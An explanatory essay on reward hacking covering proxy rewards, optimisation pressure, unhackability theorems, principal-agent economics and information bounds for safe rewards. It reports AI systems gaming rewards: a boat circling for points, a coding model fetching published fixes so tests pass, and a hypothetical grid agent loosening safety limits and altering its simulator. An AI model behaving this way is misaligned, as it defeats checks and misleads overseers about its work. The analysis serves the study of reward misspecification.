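# Robust Reward Specifications or Iterative Patching: Can a Reward Function Withstand Arbitrary Optimisation?

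## What would it mean for a reward function to withstand optimisation?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring its behaviour. A rule called the reward function turns the result of the system's actions into a number, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers use reward functions to train software that plays games and controls robots, and more recently to make language models answer helpfully and write working code. A reward function rarely captures exactly what its designers want, and with enough training a system tends to learn behaviour that scores well but isn't what they want. Researchers call this reward hacking, and they disagree about the remedy. Some want a reward function that holds up under any amount of optimisation, some expect to repair it as failures appear, and others would rather rely on it less.

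At each step, the system is in a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward R(s, a). A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of one run is the sum of its rewards, with later ones usually discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1: R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) and so on. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) write J(π) for the average return of a policy π, and call a policy optimal when no other has a higher J. This definition doesn't depend on what the designer intended, so a policy can be optimal even when the reward function is wrong.

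### True reward and proxy reward

The standard example is a boat-racing agent described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Jack Clark and Dario Amodei trained it to play CoastRunners, a game in which the point, as most people understand it, is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and the researchers assumed that this score would reflect good racing. The agent instead settled in an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a wide circle and repeatedly knocked over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way down the track, its score averaged 20 percent above that of human players and was higher than any boat could reach by completing the course normally.

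The true reward here, the function that would score every run exactly as the designers wished, would have rewarded finishing fast, but nobody wrote it down. Training instead used the game's score as a proxy reward, a stand-in that agrees with the true reward on ordinary racing but not in the lagoon. The circling is a loophole, a behaviour that the proxy scores highly and the true reward does not. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap as the true reward minus the proxy for a given output, and calls a proxy misspecified when it fails to preserve the true reward's ordering of outputs. Ranking the lagoon above the finish line does great harm because it changes that ordering, whereas scoring every run ten points too high would do none.

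A language model has no built-in reward function, so its developers have to build one. One common kind is a reward model, a second model that learns to predict human judgements. People choose between two answers, A and B, and the reward model learns scores, r(A) and r(B), whose difference predicts the choice. Under the usual Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so equal scores give an even chance and a two-point lead for A gives about 88 percent. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Some developers replace the human judges with another AI system, and Wang and colleagues point out that the proxy reward then inherits that system's blind spots.

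The other common kind of proxy is a verifier, a program or model that checks an output and turns the result into reward. In coding tasks this usually means running tests. For bug-fixing tasks with a known solution, Xiaomi's technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes one group of tests that must fail before the correct fix and pass after it, and another that must pass both times. Tests are more trustworthy than opinions for many purposes, but they cover only the cases that somebody thought of. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 recorded attempts from the data used to train one coding model. In 19.4 percent of them, the code passed its tests but behaved differently from the correct fix on a case described in the bug report.

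Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, saw no difference between the boat and a language model optimising some confusing reward that correlates with being helpful. The mechanism does seem to be the same, but the boat's failure is easier to detect. Anyone watching the screen can see a burning boat going in circles, whereas wrong code that passes every test looks like success.

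### Optimisation pressure

A flawed proxy reward does little damage when nothing optimises for it. The simplest way to optimise for it is best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from a starting model, scores each with the proxy, and keeps the highest-scoring one. The model does not change, and a larger n means stronger optimisation.

Suppose a starting policy drives the boat much as a person would, but one run in 500 (an invented figure) drifts into the lagoon and stays there. A lagoon run outscores any normal race, so it is selected whenever it appears among the n runs. With the same reward function, that happens in 0.8 percent of selections when n = 4 and in about 86 percent when n = 1,000.

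To compare different ways of pushing, researchers measure how far the resulting policy has moved from the starting one. The usual measure is the KL divergence: the average, over outputs of the new policy, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n sampling the usual expression is

log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 0.64 nats at n = 4 and 5.91 nats at n = 1,000.

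We can rank all possible outputs by proxy score on a scale from 0 to 1, so that an ordinary draw is equally likely to land anywhere on it. The best of n draws falls below a point u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. That density is also the ratio of new to old probability. The average of its logarithm is log n + (n − 1)·(−1/n), which is the expression above.

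The argument assumes that draws almost never repeat. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the expression, which earlier work had treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most make the better output certain, which is a move of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the expression grows without limit as n increases. The bound is close to the true value when each output is so improbable that the same one seldom comes up twice in n draws.

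Best-of-n sampling applies gentle pressure because its KL divergence from the starting policy grows with the logarithm of n. Going from 4 samples to 1,000 adds little more than 5 nats. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post from the period of its GPT-3 models, reports that reinforcement learning goes further. In tasks such as summarisation, training typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, and best-of-n sampling would need around 60,000 draws to move as far. The post also cautions that two methods can move the same distance from the starting policy but end at different policies. KL divergence is a useful gauge of pressure, but the same value can't be assumed to mean the same thing for different methods.

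### What "robust" can mean

A person who calls a reward function robust may be making any of three claims, and they differ enormously in what they demand.

The most demanding standard is global robustness, which requires that even the policy that scores highest on the proxy, out of all possible policies, is acceptable. Karwowski and colleagues have this standard in mind in asking when a proxy is "safe to maximise without constraint". The CoastRunners score fails it because the highest-scoring policy stays in the lagoon (or does something stranger that no one has seen). It makes no difference that most policies race properly, or that the bad one is hard to find. A related idea is the unhackable proxy, for which no change of policy can raise expected proxy reward while lowering expected true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that, when all policies are allowed, including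 those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant.

A more modest claim is that the reward is accurate up to a stated amount of optimisation, say 5 nats or 100 samples, with no guarantee beyond that. In the invented example, the boat's score is tolerable at n = 4 and useless at n = 1,000. Developers often hold a policy near its starting point by having it maximise the reward model's score minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. The safe amount of optimisation depends on how rare the loophole was to begin with. Keeping only the outputs in a given set produces a KL divergence equal to the negative logarithm of the set's original probability, so making a one-in-500 lagoon run certain takes log 500, or 6.2 nats. That is well below the 10 nats that OpenAI's summarisation models safely moved from their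 starting point. A limit measured on one task and one starting model is therefore weak evidence about another.

On-path robustness requires only that the proxy be accurate on the behaviour the policy actually shows during training. If the boat never enters the lagoon, the lagoon's score is irrelevant. But Karwowski and colleagues observe that optimising against a learned reward shifts the distribution of behaviour, so a reward that was accurate on the data used to build it can still produce a bad policy. Developers therefore have to keep checking the reward. Xiaomi's engineers first ran trials in which a coding agent attempted each task four times and a second agent, the auditor, judged every solution independently of the tests. A pass that the auditor judged wrong pointed to a possible loophole, and a failure that it judged right pointed to tests that were too strict. The engineers then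 audited the model's behaviour throughout training, because a changing policy may find shortcuts that earlier screening missed. These checks depend on the judgement of the auditor, which is itself a model.

### Kinds of patch

When a loophole does turn up, a designer can try to remove it. A patch of this sort can act in four places.

The most direct change is to the reward itself. Google DeepMind (2020) describes the boat's points as a shaping reward, which is given along the way to help the agent learn, and notes that shaping rewards can change which policy is optimal unless they are "potential-based". To make a reward potential-based, the designer assigns each position a value, such as the fraction of the course completed, and rewards the agent at every step by the change in that value (with the discount applied). A boat that circles back to where it started then loses on the second half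 of the loop whatever it gained on the first, so circling earns nothing. A cruder change is to zero the reward of any run that a reviewer has confirmed as a hack, which Xiaomi's engineers also did.

A designer can instead leave the score alone and add a constraint. For example, the boat might forfeit any run in which it travels backwards for more than a few seconds, whatever its score. Constraints are quick to write and can target only the incident that prompted them. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) adds this kind of patch round after round to simulate a society closing its loopholes.

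If the proxy is a reward model, the natural fix is to collect more labels. People compare a run where the boat circles with one where it finishes and say which they prefer, and the reward model trains on their answers. OpenAI thought a very small amount of such feedback might have kept the boat from circling. How much a new label helps depends on how the reward model generalises from it. The model might assign lower reward to being in this lagoon, to circling in general, or to boats that are on fire.

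The remaining option is to change the environment or the verifier. In CoastRunners, a programmer could stop the targets from reappearing. In Xiaomi's bug-fixing tasks, the model exploited a similar flaw. The bugs came from old versions of public software, so the fixes were already published. Given a bug in the testing tool pytest, the model installed a newer release and read the fix there. For a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, it downloaded the latest source code. The tests passed in both cases. The engineers removed build logs, cached files and later project history from the environments, and cut off network access to the published fixes. They then used a "hack agent" to search for leaks, closed the ones it found, and repeated the search until it could find no successful exploit in any environment. The agent's failure to find an exploit doesn't prove that none exists.

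Repairing a verifier may make it strict enough to reject legitimate solutions. To address this, *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) uses one model to block an exploit and another to confirm that legitimate solutions still pass.

In practice, developers combine these methods and add others that don't change the reward. Xiaomi's team also trained its model on examples of reconsidering an earlier hack and continuing properly, which changes the policy's starting behaviour but not how it is scored.

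### The positions

One position is that designers should make a reward function robust to strong optimisation before anyone relies on it. OpenAI's 2016 post on the boat expressed this ambition when it called for goals that AI agents cannot misinterpret. The strict version requires global robustness, while a milder version requires robustness within a budget large enough to cover any optimiser the designer expects to use.

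Another view is that no one can do this for a task of real-world complexity, so designers can only correct the reward as failures appear. They train, watch what the policy does, patch the reward and train again. They need on-path robustness, which must be renewed as the policy changes. The same post also leaned towards this view, expressing hope for software that would help its makers discover and address new failures quickly.

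Others think neither is necessary, as long as optimisation stays limited or the system is not built to maximise a score. OpenAI mentioned a version of this idea, in which an agent could learn to imitate human players and so would try to finish the race, as the great majority of them do.

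## Can an imperfect reward function be safe to maximise without limit?

Designers can seldom write down the true reward, so anyone who wants global robustness has to hope that an imperfect reward will work as well. Such a reward might leave out details that seldom matter, or cover only the task at hand, and still never score a worse policy above a better one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022; also published as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*) examines when this is possible, and its main theorem rules it out for almost every pair of reward functions. But this requirement is stricter than global robustness, so a reward can fail it and still be safe to maximise.

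### The definition of unhackable

Let J₁(π) be a policy's average return under the true reward and J₂(π) its average return under the proxy. Skalse and colleagues call the two rewards hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

An unhackable proxy then rules out switching from π′ to π, which is the harmful change. It still allows a switch that raises one return and leaves the other unchanged.

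Some unhackable pairs are of little use. Two rewards are equivalent if they rank every policy in the set identically, so the proxy has no relevant imperfection. A reward is trivial if every policy gets the same return, so it can't contradict another reward's ranking, but it also can't guide training. The paper examines whether any other unhackable pairs exist.

Its running example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and whose return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. Suppose the true reward is 1 for each room, but the designer forgets the kitchen, so the proxy reward is 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. This pair of reward functions is unhackable, because the robot can only raise its proxy return by cleaning at least one more room out of the attic and bedroom, which adds at least 1 to the true return. Skipping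 the kitchen at the same time subtracts only 1, so the true return can't fall.

If the designer forgets the bedroom too, the proxy reward is 1 for the attic and 0 for the bedroom and kitchen. Switching from the bedroom and kitchen to the attic alone raises the proxy return from 0 to 1 but lowers the true return from 2 to 1, so the rewards are hackable.

Rounding can cause the same problem. A proxy might give a reward of 1 for each room cleaned when the true values are 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen. Cleaning more rooms is then always better than cleaning fewer, since even the two least valuable rooms add up to 2.5. This no longer holds if the kitchen is truly worth 3, because cleaning the attic and bedroom instead of the kitchen raises the proxy return from 1 to 2 but lowers the true return from 3 to 2.5.

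The proxy that omits only the kitchen is unhackable if the robot never acts at random, as in these examples, but becomes hackable if it can. Suppose the robot tosses a coin each day, cleaning the attic on heads and nothing on tails. Its true and proxy returns both average 0.5. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen has a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 0, so switching from the kitchen to the coin toss raises the proxy return by 0.5 and lowers the true return by 0.5.

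### Why almost every pair is hackable

The coin toss works because average return has a simple structure. For each state s and action a, let F(s, a) be the expected number of times that a policy takes a in s, with later visits discounted by γ just as later rewards are. Every visit earns R(s, a), so

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. The visit counts depend on the policy and the environment, but not on the reward. Return is therefore linear in the visit counts: if one policy's counts lie halfway between those of two others, so does its return, under any reward function.

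We can picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward function as an arrow in the same space. Moving along the arrow raises the return fastest, and moving at right angles to it leaves the return unchanged. Let r₁ be the arrow for the true reward and r₂ the arrow for the proxy, both scaled to length 1, with an angle θ between them. (Only the part of each arrow that lies along possible changes in visit counts matters, because the rest adds the same amount to every policy's return.) Now take a step of t times r₂ − r₁. The returns change by

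proxy: t(r₂ − r₁)·r₂ = t(1 − cos θ)

true: t(r₂ − r₁)·r₁ = −t(1 − cos θ).

If the arrows point in different directions, 1 − cos θ is positive, so this step raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If θ is zero, one reward is a positive multiple of the other, apart from differences that don't affect how policies compare, so the two rank all policies identically.

The step also has to end at a real policy. If a policy takes every action with positive probability in every state, its action probabilities can all move slightly up or down. Skalse and colleagues prove that these small adjustments shift the visit counts in every available direction, so a short enough step from such a policy always ends at another policy. Mathematicians call a set open if each of its points has this kind of room on all sides.

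The theorem is that if a set of policies contains an open set, any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable on it are equivalent on it. The paper's abstract gives a shorter version, in which one of the two rewards must be constant, but this omits pairs that rank all policies in the same order. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions but nothing about how the environment works, whereas an earlier model of omitted attributes had to assume diminishing returns and competing uses of resources.

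The theorem still applies if a designer ignores disagreements about terrible or mostly random policies because training never ends with one. The policies whose return is within some small ε of the best still contain an open set. So do the policies that choose one action in each state with probability at least δ, as long as δ is below 1. A language model normally samples its words at random, so its policies also include such a set.

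### Finite sets of policies

The answer is more encouraging for a finite list of policies, where policies can't be varied in small steps. When an environment has finitely many states and actions, the policies that never act at random form such a list. Skalse and colleagues claimed that for any true reward and any finite list containing at least two policies with different visit counts, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward.

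*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that this isn't quite right. Suppose the list contains only policies A and B, and A is better under the true reward. Every proxy is then equivalent to the true reward if it ranks A higher, hackable if it ranks B higher, or trivial if it ties them. The same problem arises with a longer list if all the visit counts lie on a straight line. The corrected theorem therefore requires that they don't, and the rest of the original proof still holds.

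The proof gradually rotates the true reward vector until it points the opposite way, which reverses every ranking of policies. A ranking must pass through a tie before it can reverse, so at the first tie, the rotated reward treats some policies as equal that the true reward ranks differently, but it doesn't yet reverse any ranking. This reward is the proxy that the theorem guarantees. If the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line, the rotation can avoid any reward that ties every policy.

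This shows that a suitable proxy exists, but finding it this way requires knowing the true reward. The way around the main theorem is also fragile. Computers store probabilities to finite precision, so strictly speaking every trained policy comes from a finite list. But the policies on that list are so close together that presumably the only suitable proxies are those whose arrows almost coincide with the true reward's.

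*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also extends the theory to errors in a world model, a learned simulation that predicts what each action will lead to. Some systems plan inside such a simulation, and even with a perfect reward, a plan may score well there and badly in reality. The paper calls two models exploitable if some pair of policies ranks in opposite orders under them.

The earlier proof doesn't carry over, because return isn't linear in the probabilities that make up a world model. The new proof works with action probabilities. It compares the directions in which the two returns rise fastest at each policy. If those directions differ at any policy in an open set of policies, some small change to that policy raises one return and lowers the other. If they agree throughout the set, the returns rank all policies identically, which the paper proves by using the form of return as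 a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities. The result covers imperfect models as well as imperfect rewards, and includes the earlier theorem as a special case.

The encouraging theorem about finite lists has no counterpart for world models. In the paper's counterexample, one policy earns the full reward at every step, another earns nothing, and the third always falls in between. The guarantee fails because every possible world model ranks the three policies in that order. This kind of failure poses little danger.

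### A hackable reward can still be safe

The theorem proves that a harmful change of policy exists, which is far from showing that training is likely to make it. It also doesn't give the size of the harm. Suppose the true and proxy arrows are 10 degrees apart. The harmful step above lowers the true return at about 9 percent of the fastest possible rate, while a step straight along the proxy's arrow raises it at 98 percent of that rate. These figures are only a rough guide, because real training adjusts action probabilities rather than visit counts and eventually can't keep moving straight along the arrow.

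Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their definition as conservative and "arguably too strict" and stressing that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. One difficulty is that the definition treats both directions of disagreement alike. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes would get a poor proxy score for solving climate change. This makes the rewards hackable, even though there is no need to worry that the agent will learn to solve climate change and then be trained to stop. The definition is deliberately strict. It assumes nothing about the path training takes through the space of policies, because researchers understand too little about that process to rule any path out.

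The cleaning robot shows that a hackable proxy can still be safe to maximise. The three rooms have true values of 1, 1.5 and 3, and the proxy gives 1 per room, which makes the rewards hackable. But the policy with the highest proxy return cleans all three rooms, and this is also the best policy under the true reward, so the proxy is globally robust. The paper's theorem therefore doesn't establish its conclusion that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized" because they are almost certainly hackable.

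A globally robust proxy always exists. An appendix to the same paper constructs one by taking any policy that doesn't act at random and giving the system a reward of 0 when it does what that policy would do and −1 otherwise. The chosen policy is then the only optimal one. Global robustness is therefore mathematically possible, and the obstacle is how much the designer has to know. To use this construction, the designer would have to list the right action in every state, and someone who could do that would have little need for reinforcement learning.

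Another way to weaken the definition is to ignore small disagreements. For world models, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* counts a disagreement only if each return changes by more than ε, and works out how far ahead a system can plan before such disagreements become possible. The same model error matters far more when the system plans further ahead. Suppose each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and the model misplaces at most 1 percent of the probability of what happens next. With γ = 0.9, the maximum return is 10 and the disagreement can't exceed 0.83. With γ = 0.99, the maximum return is 100 and the disagreement could reach almost 50.

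A similar bound holds for rewards. If the proxy is within η of the true reward for every state and action, each policy's return under the proxy is within η/(1 − γ) of its true return. The policy that maximises the proxy is then at most 2η/(1 − γ) worse than the best policy. With η = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 2 out of 100. So an imperfect reward can be safe to maximise without limit if its error is small for every state and action. But this condition excludes loopholes, which are places where the error is large, and loopholes are the problem that designers face.

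A definition of unhackability can also compare fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the original definition "particularly strict". Its proof that a repaired reward is unhackable compares only that reward's optimal policy with a reference policy. The repaired reward counts as unhackable if its optimal policy does at least as well as the reference policy on the true reward. This is much closer to what a developer wants to know before replacing one policy with another.

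### When effort is limited

The rounded proxy was safe to maximise because the robot could clean every room. Suppose it has only two hours, and the attic and bedroom take an hour each but the kitchen takes two. It will clean the attic and bedroom, for a proxy return of 2 and a true return of 2.5, even though cleaning the kitchen would give a true return of 3. When resources are limited, doing more of what the proxy rewards means doing less of something else.

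Economists worked on this problem long before AI researchers did. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer (the principal) who pays a worker (the agent) to do several tasks. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested material and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written expression. Similarly, a factory worker paid by the piece may produce more pieces of lower quality, or wear out the machines.

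In the model, the agent divides effort among tasks. The principal's benefit depends on that division, but the principal sees only noisy measurements. Pay rises with the measurements. If the agent's cost depends on total effort, higher pay for one task draws effort away from the others. So the harder some tasks are to measure, the weaker the incentives should be for the rest. The best contract can be a fixed wage, even when some tasks can be measured well.

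Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI. They describe an output by N qualities, such as accuracy, brevity and politeness, of which an evaluation system covers only K. The AI system has a fixed budget of effort, and effort on each quality has diminishing returns. Quality i has true weight wᵢ and, if the evaluation covers it, reward weight rᵢ. The system then behaves as if its own weights were

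λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a covered quality,

(1 − λ)wᵢ for an uncovered one.

λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of behaviour driven by the evaluation rather than by the designer's actual goals. The weight on every quality the evaluation doesn't cover is multiplied by 1 − λ, while every covered quality keeps more of its weight. Effort therefore moves towards the covered qualities, and the same budget produces less true value than it could have.

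Suppose a coding system divides 100 units of effort between passing tests and writing readable code. The designer values both equally, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. Only the tests earn reward, with the same weight as their true value. The ideal split is 50–50. With λ = 0.5, the system puts 80 units into the tests and 20 into readability, and loses about 5 percent of the achievable value. With λ = 0.9, it puts 99 units into the tests and loses about 23 percent. In the model, any λ above zero causes some distortion, but the amount varies widely.

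### Is the distortion inevitable?

Wang and Huang call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". They derive this from the claim that any realisable evaluation compresses many qualities into fewer dimensions. They say they don't restrict how it does so, but the weights above restrict it to rewarding some separate qualities and giving the rest nothing.

Now suppose the coding system's reward is a single number, the sum of test performance and readability. The evaluation has one dimension and the output has two, which satisfies the paper's assumption about compression. But both qualities have a total weight of 1 whatever λ is, so the system divides its effort equally between them and no value is lost. The designer can't tell from a single number how good the code is on each quality, but only needs the number to rise when the overall value rises.

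Wang and Huang anticipate part of this objection and reply that a system with one score can improve in only one direction, which leaves all the directions at right angles to it uncontrolled. That is true, but if the score is the true objective, changes at right angles to it don't affect the true objective. The direction of the score matters here, as it did in the theorem about hackable rewards, not the number of dimensions.

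The economic literature already reflects this. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for far fewer measurements than tasks, and observe that the standard solution is to pay the agent out of the principal's own return, which fails when nobody can observe that return well enough. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by two parameters, its distortion and its risk. In a simple model where the agent doesn't mind risk and the cost of effort rises with the square of effort, distortion depends on the angle θ between what the measure rewards and what the principal values. The best contract achieves cos²θ of the possible surplus, which is 97 percent at 10 degrees and 25 percent at 60.

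The paper's conclusion may still hold for most real tasks, because designers rarely have a score equal to the true objective, and human or automated judges miss things. But counting dimensions doesn't prove this, since it depends on what designers know and can observe. The conclusion is also weaker when qualities improve together. If careful reasoning improves both accuracy and coherence, rewarding accuracy alone will improve coherence too. Wang and Huang accept that this reduces the distortion, but they expect some to remain wherever the overlap is imperfect.

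They also propose an index to predict the distortion before deployment. It divides the system's weight on each quality by its true weight, so a value above 1 predicts too much effort on that quality and a low value predicts neglect. For example, if human raters can't tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasant error, the reward will give too much weight to pleasing the user. The index for that quality will then be above 1, which predicts flattery. Developers can estimate the reward weights by testing how the reward model's score responds to each quality, but they must get the true weights from experts or users. A developer who had reliable true weights could use them to correct the reward for every quality it already measures, so the index is most useful for finding qualities that the reward misses.

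### Do more tools make it worse?

Wang and Huang make a further claim about agents that use tools, such as web browsers and programs that run code. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, namely whether the agent uses it correctly. Each pair of tools that interact adds another, such as whether the agent passes the output of one properly to the other. With T tools, and a fraction α of pairs interacting, the number of qualities is at least

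T + αT(T − 1)/2.

This grows with the square of T. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, and each quality costs at least some fixed amount to check, the share of qualities that evaluators check falls towards zero.

The arithmetic is correct, but how much it matters depends on α. Suppose evaluators can check five qualities per tool and the number of qualities is the smallest the formula allows. If every pair of tools interacts, evaluators cover 50 of 55 qualities with 10 tools and 500 of 5,050 with 100 tools, a drop from 91 percent to 10 percent. If only one pair in ten interacts, 100 tools produce 595 qualities and evaluators still cover 84 percent. If each tool interacts with at most ten others, however many tools there are, the number of qualities grows only in proportion to the number of tools, and coverage needn't fall.

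The assumption that each quality takes a fixed amount of resources to check is also doubtful. A test of the finished result, such as whether the agent booked the right flight, can catch errors in many interactions at once. It can't show where an error happened, but that may not matter for assigning reward.

Falling coverage does not imply growing harm either. Wang and Huang argue that distortion rises as coverage falls, and conclude that hacking becomes more severe without bound. But their main result proves only that some distortion exists when coverage is incomplete. The coding example, extended to many equally valuable qualities, shows that the loss can shrink as coverage falls. With λ = 0.5, the loss is 5.1 percent when the evaluation covers half the qualities, 3.5 percent when it covers a tenth, and 0.5 percent when it covers a hundredth. With λ = 0.9, the loss rises from 22.6 percent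 at a half to 42.5 percent at a tenth, then falls to 22.7 percent at a hundredth.

The loss eventually shrinks because the qualities the evaluation doesn't cover keep their correct weights relative to one another. Without any evaluation, the system in the model would divide its effort perfectly. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for fixed wages. It is plausible for a teacher who cares about her pupils, but much less so for an AI system that learned what to do from the evaluation. The worry about tools may well be justified, but the model as written doesn't establish it.

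Software based on the claim has the same uncertainties. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for examining reward models, estimates distortion from the number of test questions that target each quality, then multiplies that estimate by a factor that grows with the number of tools. With ten tools the factor is about 6.6, so any initial estimate above roughly 0.15 reaches the maximum of 1. The factor depends on the number of possible *sets* of tools, which grows much faster than the number of pairs. The documentation describes the factor as a heuristic, and the library's warnings can't count as evidence for the theory.

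Wang and Huang predict that the same model will do worse on the qualities nobody evaluates when it is given more tools. Researchers could test this by varying the number of tools and scoring those qualities separately, without using the scores in training. Wang and Huang leave such experiments to future work.

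## How much information would a safe reward function need?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to measure how much a designer would have to know to write a globally robust proxy. They prove that, under certain conditions, a proxy that is safe under perfect optimisation must carry a minimum number of bits of information about the true reward. They also argue that on realistic tasks this minimum is far more than any designer could supply. The theorem is fairly simple, but it is harder to determine how large the minimum is and whether the conditions describe the systems people build.

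### Bits about what the designer wants

In Marklund and colleagues' model, the designer gives an agent a proxy reward. The agent learns how its environment works, then chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. This produces an outcome, which can be as detailed as a record of everything observed afterwards. The true reward and the proxy both depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent produced it. The researchers call such rewards consequentialist. These rewards are appealing because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. The alternative, which the researchers call deontological, is to score the agent's actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate people.

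The agent starts out uncertain about the true reward, and the proxy reduces that uncertainty. The average reduction is the mutual information between the two rewards, measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Suppose everything the designer conveys fits in a message of k bits, such as a file of human judgements. Then k can't be smaller than the mutual information, because k bits can distinguish at most 2ᵏ messages and no later processing can add information about what the designer wants. (If the length of the message can vary, its average may be slightly shorter. For 8.5 million bits, the saving is about 25 bits.)

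This makes mutual information a lower bound on the designer's work, but a high value doesn't make a proxy safe, because much of the information might be irrelevant to safety, such as which fonts the designer likes.

### Two kinds of ignorance

To say what counts as a catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues compare two agents that know nothing about what the designer wants.

The first follows an uninformed policy, chosen without information about the environment or the true reward. Their example is a humanoid robot controlled by a neural network with random settings. It falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. V₀ is the highest average true reward an uninformed policy can achieve, and they think of it as the value of the world before anyone deploys the AI.

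The second agent understands its environment perfectly but maximises an uninformed reward, such as the output of another random network that turns camera images into scores. A superintelligent robot with this goal would do everything it could to produce the highest-scoring images, and the resulting world might look nothing like ours. Let V̄ be the average true reward that results from the best uninformed reward function, and σ̄ its standard deviation.

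Both agents know equally little about what the designer wants, but only the second can greatly change the world. If the present world is much better than a typical attainable one, V̄ will be much lower than V₀. Marklund and colleagues choose a safety threshold V† between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, and call average performance below it catastrophic.

Their more concrete example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If it acts at random, it will struggle to get even one change accepted. Suppose instead that it is highly capable, and that its reward depends on the number of outages and whether its code passes simulated tests. Most outages happen because protective systems shut equipment down when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, which creates a serious risk of a catastrophic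 blackout.

### The theorem

The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about. Average this over the environments the agent might face, and let p be the figure for the most attainable outcome. If maximising the proxy gives an average true reward of at least V†, then

mutual information ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2),

where D is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no events with those probabilities:

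D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

The theorem requires two strong conditions. The true rewards of different outcomes must be independent draws from the same distribution, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. The range of results the agent can achieve must also be independent of the true reward, so knowing what is possible reveals nothing about what is good.

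The set-up also assumes that the designer builds the proxy knowing only what the true reward reveals about the environment, while the agent knows the environment completely and maximises the proxy exactly. True rewards lie between −1 and 1, and V̄ is at least zero. The remaining assumptions are technical: outcomes, policies and possible environments are countable; the proxy has a highest-ranked outcome, then a next-highest and so on (with ties allowed); the required maximisers exist; and the agent breaks ties by a fixed rule based on outcomes.

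### A worked case

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the proof with a toy problem, to which we can add numbers. Every outcome has a true reward of either 1 (good) or 0 (bad). One outcome in a thousand is good, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. An uninformed policy leads to a good outcome 95 percent of the time, and the safety threshold is 0.9.

Now assign each outcome at random to one of a million groups, and suppose that only one group will turn out to be attainable. The agent will discover which one and choose the outcome in it with the highest proxy reward. The designer doesn't know which group it will be, so the proxy needs a good favourite in nine groups out of ten. Without any information, a group's favourite is good one time in a thousand. Raising that chance to 0.9 takes at least

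0.9 log₂(0.9/0.001) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.999) ≈ 8.5 bits.

Nothing learned about one group helps with another, so the designer must pay this price a million times. The total is 8.5 million bits, or about a megabyte. (The general theorem, which has to allow for the spread σ̄, gives a looser bound of about 4.8 million.)

A proxy that meets the threshold need not be much larger than this. The designer could list 2.3 million good outcomes and rank them above everything else, which gives a 90 percent chance that at least one is attainable. Identifying each outcome takes about 11 bits, so the whole list takes roughly 26 million bits.

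Performance also declines gradually when the designer supplies too few bits. With 4 million bits, the average true reward can't exceed about 0.5, and with 1 million, about 0.17. An average just below the threshold counts as catastrophic by definition, but whether it would be a disaster in the ordinary sense depends on the threshold.

### How large is the bound on a real task?

A megabyte is easy to supply, but Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be enormously larger. For the coding agent, an outcome is a record of future requests, data and test logs, and they suggest that describing one might take terabytes. Since any particular outcome is unlikely to be attainable, the designer would need a contingency plan covering perhaps millions or billions of outcomes, which would bring the total to millions or billions of terabytes.

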